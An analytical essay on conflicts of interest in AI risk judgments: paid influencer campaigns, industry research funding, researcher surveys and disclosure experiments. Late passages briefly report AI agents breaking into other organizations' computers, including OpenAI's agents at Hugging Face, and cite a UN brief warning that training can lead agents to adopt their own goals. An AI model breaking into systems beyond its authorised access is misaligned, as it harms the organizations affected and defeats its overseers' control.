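Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic in November, found that over 80 influencers on X had probably been paid, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. Most didn't disclose any payment. Dowdell traced at least two dozen AI-related campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers when people click their links or take some other action.

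Dowdell found the campaigns by following shortened links, which briefly passed through a tracking address before reaching an article. The address appears to belong to Urban Legend and included a code for the influencer and the campaign. One post was openly labeled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, and several supported Nvidia's interests, such as chip sales to China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious or pro-safety.

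The links are strong evidence of a paid campaign but weaker evidence of who paid, because Nvidia could benefit from a campaign that somebody else bought. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Johnston has reported two related operations in Model Republic. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes a site with AI-generated articles attacking the industry's critics, and links it to Targeted Victory, a firm at the center of Leading the Future's operation. *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang* describes a network of fake accounts that attacked export controls, and traces it to an Israeli influence operation.

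Safety groups recruit influencers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they have approached popular science educators, and that the British nonprofit ControlAI worked with creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Model Republic has an obvious reason to investigate the industry's campaigns first, so we can't tell from its reports which side recruits more influencers.

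An influencer paid per click may have no view about AI. These paid campaigns make skepticism look more common than it is, so 80 people recommending similar articles should count as something closer to one. We can learn almost nothing from the campaigns about the judgment of someone who has studied AI and thinks the danger is small.

### Has money changed a skeptic's view?

The most useful evidence would be a record of what skeptics said before and after they gained or lost a stake in AI. If investors became less worried when they bought shares and more worried when they sold them, financial influence would be a likely explanation. Public evidence of this kind is scarce, and the donations don't provide it, because donors may be acting on views they already held. Andreessen, for example, may have given $25 million to Leading the Future because he already thought the fears were foolish.

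The computer scientist Andrew Ng is a partial counterexample. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He launched a fund to build AI companies about three years later, so the fund can't have caused that opinion. But when he made the comparison, he already earned his living from AI as chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Many prominent skeptics in the industry had also made careers in AI before the public began to argue about its dangers.

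Skeptics without a financial stake are better evidence that the view doesn't depend on money. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the nonprofit Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun in a 2023 public debate that AI was not an existential threat. His employer's interests are some reason to discount his argument, but they can't explain why she reached a similar conclusion.

Many OpenAI employees have a financial interest in the company, but they disagreed about regulation far more than they would have if owning part of an AI company largely determined people's views on it. Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, while other employees gave money to committees that opposed it. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from staff. Ron Conway, an investor who had also supported the group, regretted his donation, according to an employee.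 Conway and Brockman may have changed their minds about AI, or they may only have found the donations embarrassing.

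## Do AI findings and risk estimates differ by employer or funder?

People who work at OpenAI disagree with each other about regulation, but an employer could still shift its employees' average opinion. Researchers have to count many papers or survey many people to detect such an effect.

### Industry money in AI research

The Grey Hoodie Project (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's and included one of the first counts of AI professors' ties to technology companies. The Abdallas searched the CVs of computer science professors who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 83 professors whose funding they could determine, 48 (58 percent) had received money from a large technology company. When they also counted earlier jobs and support as students, 32 of the 33 professors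 who worked on the ethics of AI had some tie. An old internship is a much weaker tie than a current grant, but readers can't assume that a professor is independent of the industry.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) used the acknowledgments in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded each one. Companies funded 0.6 percent of the papers in 1998, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. The true shares are probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder.

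| | Industry funding | Public or nonprofit funding | No stated funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Average age of the work they cite | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |
| Share of their citations that go to the ten fields industry-funded papers cite most | 77 percent | 75 percent | 72 percent |

Only the difference in citations is large, and funding still accounts for only about 1.8 percent of the variation in citations (the correlation of 0.133, squared), not the 13.3 percent that Gnewuch and Ruas state. Industry-funded, publicly funded and unfunded papers all cited their own group more than average. Industry-funded papers did so the least, by about two percentage points, though Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as insular on this basis. The "recency bias" in the paper's full title amounts to about three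 months.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers with industry ties study. Academics who study social media depend on companies for data, much as AI researchers do. The team took 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for authors with ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie if a company had employed or funded an author, or if its staff had written papers with the author, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

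The team found ties for 49 percent of the articles, but readers could have learned of a tie from the article itself in only 20 percent. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the journal's rules covered. The real figures may be higher. When the team checked the CVs of academics who had edited these articles, it found that public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

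The 49 percent doesn't mean that half the field works with industry, because one author's tie was enough to count a whole article, and only 21 percent of the authors had one. If researchers teamed up at random, the chance that an article with three authors had at least one tie would be

1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51 percent

Long relationships with industry were even rarer. If we add up the years each company supported each author, a tenth of the authors account for 79 percent of the total.

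Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the articles into five subjects according to the earlier work they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This resembles the tobacco companies' grants for research on genes and stress, because even an accurate study of people who share false headlines directs attention to users and away from the product. But ties were no more common than expected in research on mental health, where the companies face some of their most damaging accusations. Companies may also find it easier to provide data for some kinds of study than others.

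These counts cover funding, citations and subjects, so they don't measure bias in conclusions about AI risk. A paper can have an industry sponsor and many citations without reaching any conclusion about risk. To find bias, someone would have to classify what each paper concludes, as Barnes and Bero did with reviews of passive smoking, and then compare papers that assessed the same evidence.

### Asking researchers about extinction

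Surveys address the question more directly because they ask researchers about risk. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2,778 who responded in 2023. AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 round, which had 1,580 respondents, in September 2026. According to Alexander, over half of the 2024 respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He adds that 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

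Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 5 percent for the probability that advances in AI would cause extinction at any time, 5 percent for the next 100 years, and 10 percent for extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the median for that version should have been no higher than for the general one. Perhaps it was higher because the question gave people a scenario to picture. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, depending on the question.

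A different experiment found a far larger effect. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, told people about rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies that only one study has found this, and that someone who meant a tiny number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She is probably right about the people who typed 5, but the experiment is a reason not to compare estimates unless the questions were worded the same way.

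Researchers in industry and academia answered the same questions in 2023, and both groups gave medians of at least 5 percent, so industry researchers as a whole probably don't dismiss the danger. The two groups could still differ, since one median could be 5 percent and the other 10. Many industry researchers also work for companies that don't build frontier models.

### Did the funders shape the question?

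Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* drew attention to the AI Impacts survey's framing and to links with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has funded AI Impacts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) also object that an organization focused on existential risk asked researchers to estimate the probability of extinction. They think this hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

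Grace thinks it unlikely that funders biased the survey. She says her team has had little reason to please them because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, about 2,000 of whom received $50 each, to encourage people without strong opinions to reply. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please the donor. These are reasonable arguments that nobody adjusted the results. But a donor who worries about extinction can influence a field just by paying for surveys about it, and donors' interest in the question could also explain why funding was easy to find.

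Her statistical evidence is better. Critics suspect that people who already worry about AI are keener to take part. Only 10.3 percent of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. Suppose that every one of them gave a very high estimate and that none of them belonged in the sample. Without them, the median would be the answer that is now at about the 45th percentile:

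(100 − 10.3) / 2 ≈ 45

The median answer there was still 5 percent, as it was among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. Worried volunteers are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though the choice of question may still have affected it.

### A different question

O'Donovan and colleagues, who work at University College London (UCL), asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. Only 3.4 percent of answers to this question mentioned existential risk, while 10.6 percent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 percent other misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and 7.1 percent jobs.

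The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity can still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey also thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The 3.4 percent also depends on how the UCL team divided up the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Together with existential risk, these add up to

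3.4 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 12.0 percent

which is more than malicious use. This is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into up to three categories and some of these answers weren't about catastrophe. But someone who wanted to emphasize extinction could have grouped the same answers very differently.

The UCL researchers regard existential risk as speculative and would rather have officials work on harms that already concern the public. Their question produced a result that suits this view, and AI Impacts' question produced one that suits its donors. Both teams published their questions, so this is not evidence of dishonesty.

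The teams even disagree about the UCL survey's response rate, because they count different people. Grace puts it at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for her own 2023 survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent. Of those invited, 7.6 percent started the survey, 5.3 percent finished it, and 4.3 percent were in the final analysis. All three rates are low enough that the people who replied may differ from those who didn't.

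O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL also found that researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI risks, as their employers' interests would predict. Almost none of them named environmental harm as their main worry, while 2 percent of university researchers did. But company researchers were also more worried about hype (7 percent against 4) and jobs (9 percent against 7), and neither worry suits an AI company's interests. The team doesn't list existential risk among the differences between employers.

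With 51 categories, we would expect two or three to differ between employers by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the small gap over jobs is weak evidence. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps over hype and the environment. Still, researchers' beliefs about the technology mattered more than where they worked. Among those who didn't think artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 10 percent worried most about hype and 1 percent named existential risk or alignment. Among those who did, the figures were 2 percent and 5 percent.

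Researchers answered these surveys in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents broke into other organizations' computers and before METR measured a large speedup in AI research at Anthropic. Alexander expects researchers would give higher estimates today.

### Why experts may be more worried than forecasters

Researchers have documented larger differences in risk estimates between experts and general forecasters than between industry and academia. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, who have very good records on shorter-term questions, often about politics and economics. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 percent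 and about 2 percent.

The experts may simply know more about AI. But people also choose their careers, and that alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 students think AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, while the other 9,000 put it at 0.5 percent. If a fifth of the worried students and 1 percent of the others go into AI safety, the field will have

1,000 × 0.20 = 200 worried people

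9,000 × 0.01 = 90 others

Selection into the field can produce a median estimate of 10 percent among experts and 0.5 percent among students, even if working in the field changes nobody's mind and no funder rewards high estimates. The tournament's participants show signs of this selection. About four in ten of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with about one in ten of the superforecasters.

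The definition of an expert can have the same effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries and required each to have at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI lab, a safety organization or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial research contributions in the field. These requirements are sensible, but they would exclude someone who looked into AI risk for six months, decided the concerns were unfounded and returned to chemistry.

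| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording |
| AI experts in the forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3 percent |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent |
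| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25 percent |

The 25 percent in the last row comes from people who have built their careers around these dangers, as selection would predict, but it also covers dangers other than AI and is more recent. Selection doesn't explain why the conference authors, most of whom don't work on risk, gave higher figures than the tournament's AI experts. That may be because the conference authors' question included disempowerment.

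Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where predictions of dramatic change are usually wrong. One early test in the tournament was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this about a 2 percent chance and experts about 9 percent, and it happened in July 2025. The experts were less wrong, but the question was about AI's capabilities, and someone can predict those correctly and still overestimate the danger.

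Funding does not explain the gap well, because Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the tournament, which produced some of the most reassuring estimates published. The institute's choice of participants mattered more than what the donor presumably wanted.

### When people change jobs

If employers influence risk estimates, people's estimates should change after they switch jobs, whereas if worried people leave and relaxed people stay, the change should come before the switch. The best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google since 2013.

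In 2015 The New Yorker reported that Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and that he already feared governments would use it to terrorize people. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He announced his departure in May, explaining that he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, which he said had acted responsibly.

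Hinton's expectations changed before he left Google, so his departure looks more like selection than influence. Google may still have affected what he said in public. While he worked there he said "not inconceivable", which could mean 1 percent or 50 percent, and he gave his range of 10 to 50 percent only after he left. We can't tell whether his private estimate also rose after he resigned.

Yoshua Bengio is a rough comparison because he became alarmed in the same year as Hinton but never left his university. Both men had seen language models improve rapidly, which explains their change of mind more simply than anything about Google does. It doesn't explain why Hinton was less worried before 2023, but Bengio had been less worried too, and he didn't work for a technology company.

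Alexander mentions Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start an alignment nonprofit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. In 2023 Christiano also gave separate estimates of 22 percent for an AI takeover and 46 percent for humanity irreversibly damaging its future by any route within ten years of building powerful AI. Comparing an earlier estimate of takeover with the later estimate of "doom" would make him seem much more pessimistic after leaving OpenAI, even if his views hadn't changed.

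Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction, from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. When he joined Anthropic in 2025, he still gave the danger a double-digit probability, so he wasn't drawn there by a belief that AI was safe. But he wrote this as he arrived, so it can't show how years at Anthropic might affect his judgment.

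Yann LeCun was unworried about AI risk when he worked at Meta and, as Alexander notes, still is now that he runs his own AI company. This is weak evidence that his employer didn't influence his view, because both jobs would push him toward the same one.

Being paid by an AI lab doesn't stop some employees from giving very high risk estimates, although most of their colleagues have never published a number. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a period.

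These are all unusual cases. People who resign over safety, as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon did, have a reason to tell the public, while a researcher who joins a lab and slowly stops worrying has no particular reason to. If labs mostly reassure the people they hire, a list of famous departures would not show it.

### A study that could isolate influence

A better study would question the same people before and after they changed employer or funder, and compare them with similar people who didn't. The comparison is necessary because events can change everyone's mind at once, as they did in 2023. Influence would then be roughly

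(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

where A₁ and A₂ are the average estimates of the people who moved, before and after, and B₁ and B₂ are those of the people who stayed where they were. Suppose that researchers who joined labs went from 10 to 12 percent over two years, while similar researchers who stayed at universities went from 10 to 20 percent. The new lab employees would have become more worried, but by 8 percentage points less than their peers. Someone who looked only at the lab employees would conclude that the job had not reassured them.

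AI Impacts could start on this fairly cheaply, because it has kept its questions almost identical between rounds. It would need to link each person's answers over time and record where they worked. The answers should be confidential, so the study measures what people believe instead of what their employer lets them publish.

A researcher who becomes less worried after joining a lab might have taken the job because her views were already changing. Funders could avoid this problem when studying grants. For example, a foundation with twice as many good applicants as it can fund could choose among them by lottery, then question both the winners and the losers two years later. Labs are unlikely to hire by lottery, so researchers would need another way to test an employer's influence. New employees also learn things that outsiders don't know, which could change their views regardless of incentives.

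Researchers could rule out differences in information by adapting Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment with forensic psychologists. They would recruit assessors from labs, safety organizations and universities and give them identical files on a frontier model, with the developer's name removed. A random half would be told that a lab had commissioned the assessment, and the rest that a safety organization had. If the two groups' assessments differed, that would show that the supposed client had influenced them. Differences between assessors with different employers would show only that they read the same evidence differently, which could be due to selection, past influence or something they had learned at work.

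Such an experiment would need a lot of people. A common rule of thumb for the number required in each of two groups is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the size of the gap in standard deviations. To detect a gap of 0.55, the smallest of the clear effects on the psychologists' PCL-R scores, researchers would need about 53 people per group. For a gap of 0.25, they would need 256 per group, or 512 assessors in total, and it might be hard to find that many people who are qualified to assess a frontier model. Many of them also know one another and might guess the purpose of the study.

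The files should include some questions whose answers the researchers can check within months, such as whether the model will pass a particular hacking test with better tools. The answers would show which assessors were more accurate, as well as which ones disagreed. If the supposed client changed people's estimates of extinction risk but not their predictions about the hacking test, the influence would be limited to judgments that nobody can yet check.

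## Does disclosing conflicts of interest help?

A study that separated influence from selection would take years, but readers have to decide now how far to trust a lab's risk report or a campaign group's warning. The easiest way to help them is to tell them who pays the author. Readers who know about a conflict of interest can give the author's judgment less weight, and experts who expect their interests to become public may avoid the conflict or take more care to be fair.

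Medicine has the most experience with disclosing conflicts of interest. Many medical journals use a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors list all support for the work itself, plus any related grants, consulting fees, patents, shares, paid travel and board seats from the past three years. They don't have to give amounts, and editors mostly take their word for it, so conflicts can go unreported. In social media research, most of the articles with industry ties didn't disclose them.

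The American register Open Payments doesn't rely on doctors' honesty, because drug and device companies must report nearly every payment they make to a doctor, including meals. Since 2014 anyone has been able to look up a doctor by name and see the amounts. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a working paper from Chapman University, reviews studies of such laws. The federal law behind Open Payments had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that posted payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more, perhaps because only larger payments seemed worth the embarrassment. A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but the drop included generic drugs as well as branded ones, so it isn't clear that patients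 were better off.

### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure can also make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students who played either advisers or estimators. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Each of six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06 in coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, after reading an adviser's suggestion.

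Estimators earned $5 if they came within 50 cents of the true value. They earned 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they wanted the estimator to be accurate. The others earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, from $1 for an overestimate of 50 cents to $1, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. For about half of these advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion describing how the adviser was paid.

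| Average per jar | Shared interest, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators did become more skeptical. The gap between the average suggestion and the average guess grew from $3.35 to $6.02, an extra discount of $2.67. But this was less than the extra exaggeration, so the average guess rose by

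$4.00 − $2.67 = $1.33

The estimators' errors also grew by about 30 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger exaggeration or the larger errors. The evidence that estimators earned less is borderline, and the rise in their average guess could easily be due to chance.

A flaw in the experiment was that students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess after a disclosed conflict was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off.

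Cain and his colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people either estimated the prices of four houses near their university or advised the estimators. Each estimator had detailed information about the houses and kept the same adviser for all four rounds. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394. This time disclosure clearly made estimators discount the advice more, and discounting usually brought them closer to the true price. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

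### Why the warning backfired

Cain offers two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect listeners to discount their advice, and so exaggerate more to compensate. Or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect he calls moral licensing. The results of the coin experiment fit both explanations. If moral licensing contributes, a lab employee who has disclosed her shares might feel freer to choose the more reassuring of two wordings.

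Listeners discount biased advice too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate the population of the United States, then 281 million, after suggesting either 422 million or 141 million. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, and others that it came from someone who wanted a low one. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings made no significant difference.

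People also tend to think of bias as dishonesty, so they see nothing to correct if the adviser seems honest. Cain cites research in which patients accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine that they affected their own doctor. A disclosure can even increase trust, because it makes the adviser look open.

The advisers in these experiments couldn't give up their conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) later ran three experiments in which advisers could give it up, and disclosure made them more likely to do so, apparently because they liked having nothing to declare. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure also reduced bias where advisers were used to putting the client first, as in medicine. But *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports an experiment in which advisers with a reputation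 to protect gave advice with little bias until the researchers introduced disclosure.

If these results apply to AI, disclosure should help most when the person disclosing can refuse the money, as when a professor is deciding whether to accept a speaking fee from a lab. A lab that writes its own risk report can't avoid having a stake in the report's conclusions.

### How much should a reader discount?

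Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a reviewer then rates its risk "low" or "high". A neutral reviewer rates 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of dangerous ones "low". A reviewer who would like the model to be safe rates 99 percent of safe models and 80 percent of dangerous ones "low".

If the interested reviewer says "low", the chance that the model is dangerous is

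(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 17 percent

| | After "low" | After "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral reviewer | 8 percent | 64 percent |
| Reviewer who wants the model to be safe | 17 percent | 83 percent |

A reader learns almost nothing from the interested reviewer's "low" rating, because she would probably have given it anyway. But her "high" is more convincing than the neutral reviewer's, because she rarely gives a safe model that rating. Courts use similar reasoning when they allow secondhand evidence of a statement that went against the speaker's interest. A reader who ignored her ratings because of her conflict of interest would keep their estimate at 20 percent and miss the strongest warning in the table.

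The same rule applies to campaigners. Suppose a reviewer who is keen to find danger rates the risk as "high" for 99 percent of dangerous models and 70 percent of safe ones. Her "high" rating would raise the reader's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous only to 26 percent, while her "low" rating would cut it to under 1 percent.

Real readers don't have these percentages. They learn from a disclosure that a conflict exists, but not how strongly it affects the reviewer, and sometimes not in which direction. For example, people who think danger is good advertising would not treat a lab's "high" risk rating as a statement against its interest. Admissions of carelessness are easier to judge. Anthropic's admission that it had overlooked a gap in its weapons filters made the company look neither safe nor impressive, so readers have good reason to believe the admission.

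### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them, while earlier models had solved under 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. TechCrunch reported in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

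Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until about when o3 was announced, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with the contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10 percent. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had since updated the problems. But for several weeks before the disclosure, readers could easily have assumed that the benchmark had no connection to OpenAI. An earlier disclosure would have warned them, but only a test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen could show whether its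 score was sound.

Epoch is now much more open about its funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI's support for developing FrontierMath and two more projects for the company in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. Epoch promises to disclose any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, and says it invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It also lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so readers can see money from a funder that worries about AI as well as from a lab. Epoch gives the amounts for most donations but not for its work with OpenAI and other clients, and it may leave out projects worth less than $30,000.

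### The UN's AI panel

The UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. According to the UN's FAQ on the panel, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that officials assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed that members would recuse themselves from certain decisions.

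The public saw much less of this. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts, the conditions or its members' own interests. They said this was not evidence of capture. They noted that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They also disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the AI panel.

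At least one of the funders, Omidyar Network, has owned part of a frontier lab. It disclosed in April 2024 that it had bought nearly 50,000 Anthropic shares, according to *The Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest Allegations*, by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation.

On September 21, the panel published a brief on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Four days later, Byline Times (2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the outlet exposed the panel's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic funders. The admission doesn't show that the ties affected the brief.

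The brief was unflattering to OpenAI. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel saw neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. These findings deserve extra weight if ties to OpenAI's funders made the panel protective of the company, but less if ties to Anthropic's funders made it keener to criticize a rival. Readers can't tell which is true from a list of ties, but they might be able to from the technical evidence about the break-in.

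Governments can also create conflicts of interest. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that Ukraine's representative objected to Russia's nominee for the UN's AI panel because the nominee reportedly helped manage a state-owned bank. Part of the difficulty is that the panel began without settled rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that didn't specify how the panel would set its procedures.

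Institutions may also check each of an expert's roles separately. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also advises a British research program that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. When asked about the program in the House of Lords, the government replied that its advisers don't choose who gets grants. Kahl notes that the government was also asked what interests the advisers had declared and when they had to step aside, and didn't answer. He presents this as a question for the government, not as an accusation against Bengio.

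The European Union relies less on disclosure for its scientific panel on AI, which excludes anyone who works for, or has a contract with, a company that provides AI systems. This rule removes the most obvious conflict, but it also excludes the people who know the newest models best.

### A more useful disclosure

In many disclosures, researchers name an employer and say that it had no influence. For example, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) states in a footnote that Marks works for the bank NatWest and that the bank had no role in the research. This disclosure is probably enough for a study of how chatbots rate gains and losses.

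*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends priorities for protecting AI systems, and some of its authors sell that protection. In their disclosure statement, they therefore link each interest to particular recommendations. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems for frontier labs, and two of them own shares in it. The authors acknowledge that specifications for security testing and protocols for auditing AI companies could expand Irregular's market, and that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. They also link another author's startup, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, to the recommendations on overseeing agents.

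Standards for security testing came second in the ranking by cost-effectiveness, and a reader who knows from the disclosure that Irregular's staff helped design the process can look harder at that result. The disclosure is still incomplete because it doesn't discuss Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that employs another author.

The team also gave the full statement to its peer reviewers, who had no financial stake in the recommendations, and asked them whether the method could have favored the authors' companies. Gekker and colleagues cite research showing that such information leads reviewers to scrutinize papers more closely. But in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave some of a medical journal's reviewers the authors' disclosure forms, and those reviewers rated the papers' quality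 almost exactly as the others did. Asking reviewers specific questions about the conflict, as Gekker's team did, may work better than handing them a form.

### Deciding before seeing the results

Disclosure leaves the conflicted person free to make all the same choices, whereas preregistration removes some of them. Before seeing the results, researchers publish a dated plan that states what they will measure and how they will analyze it, so they can no longer pick whichever outcome looks best.

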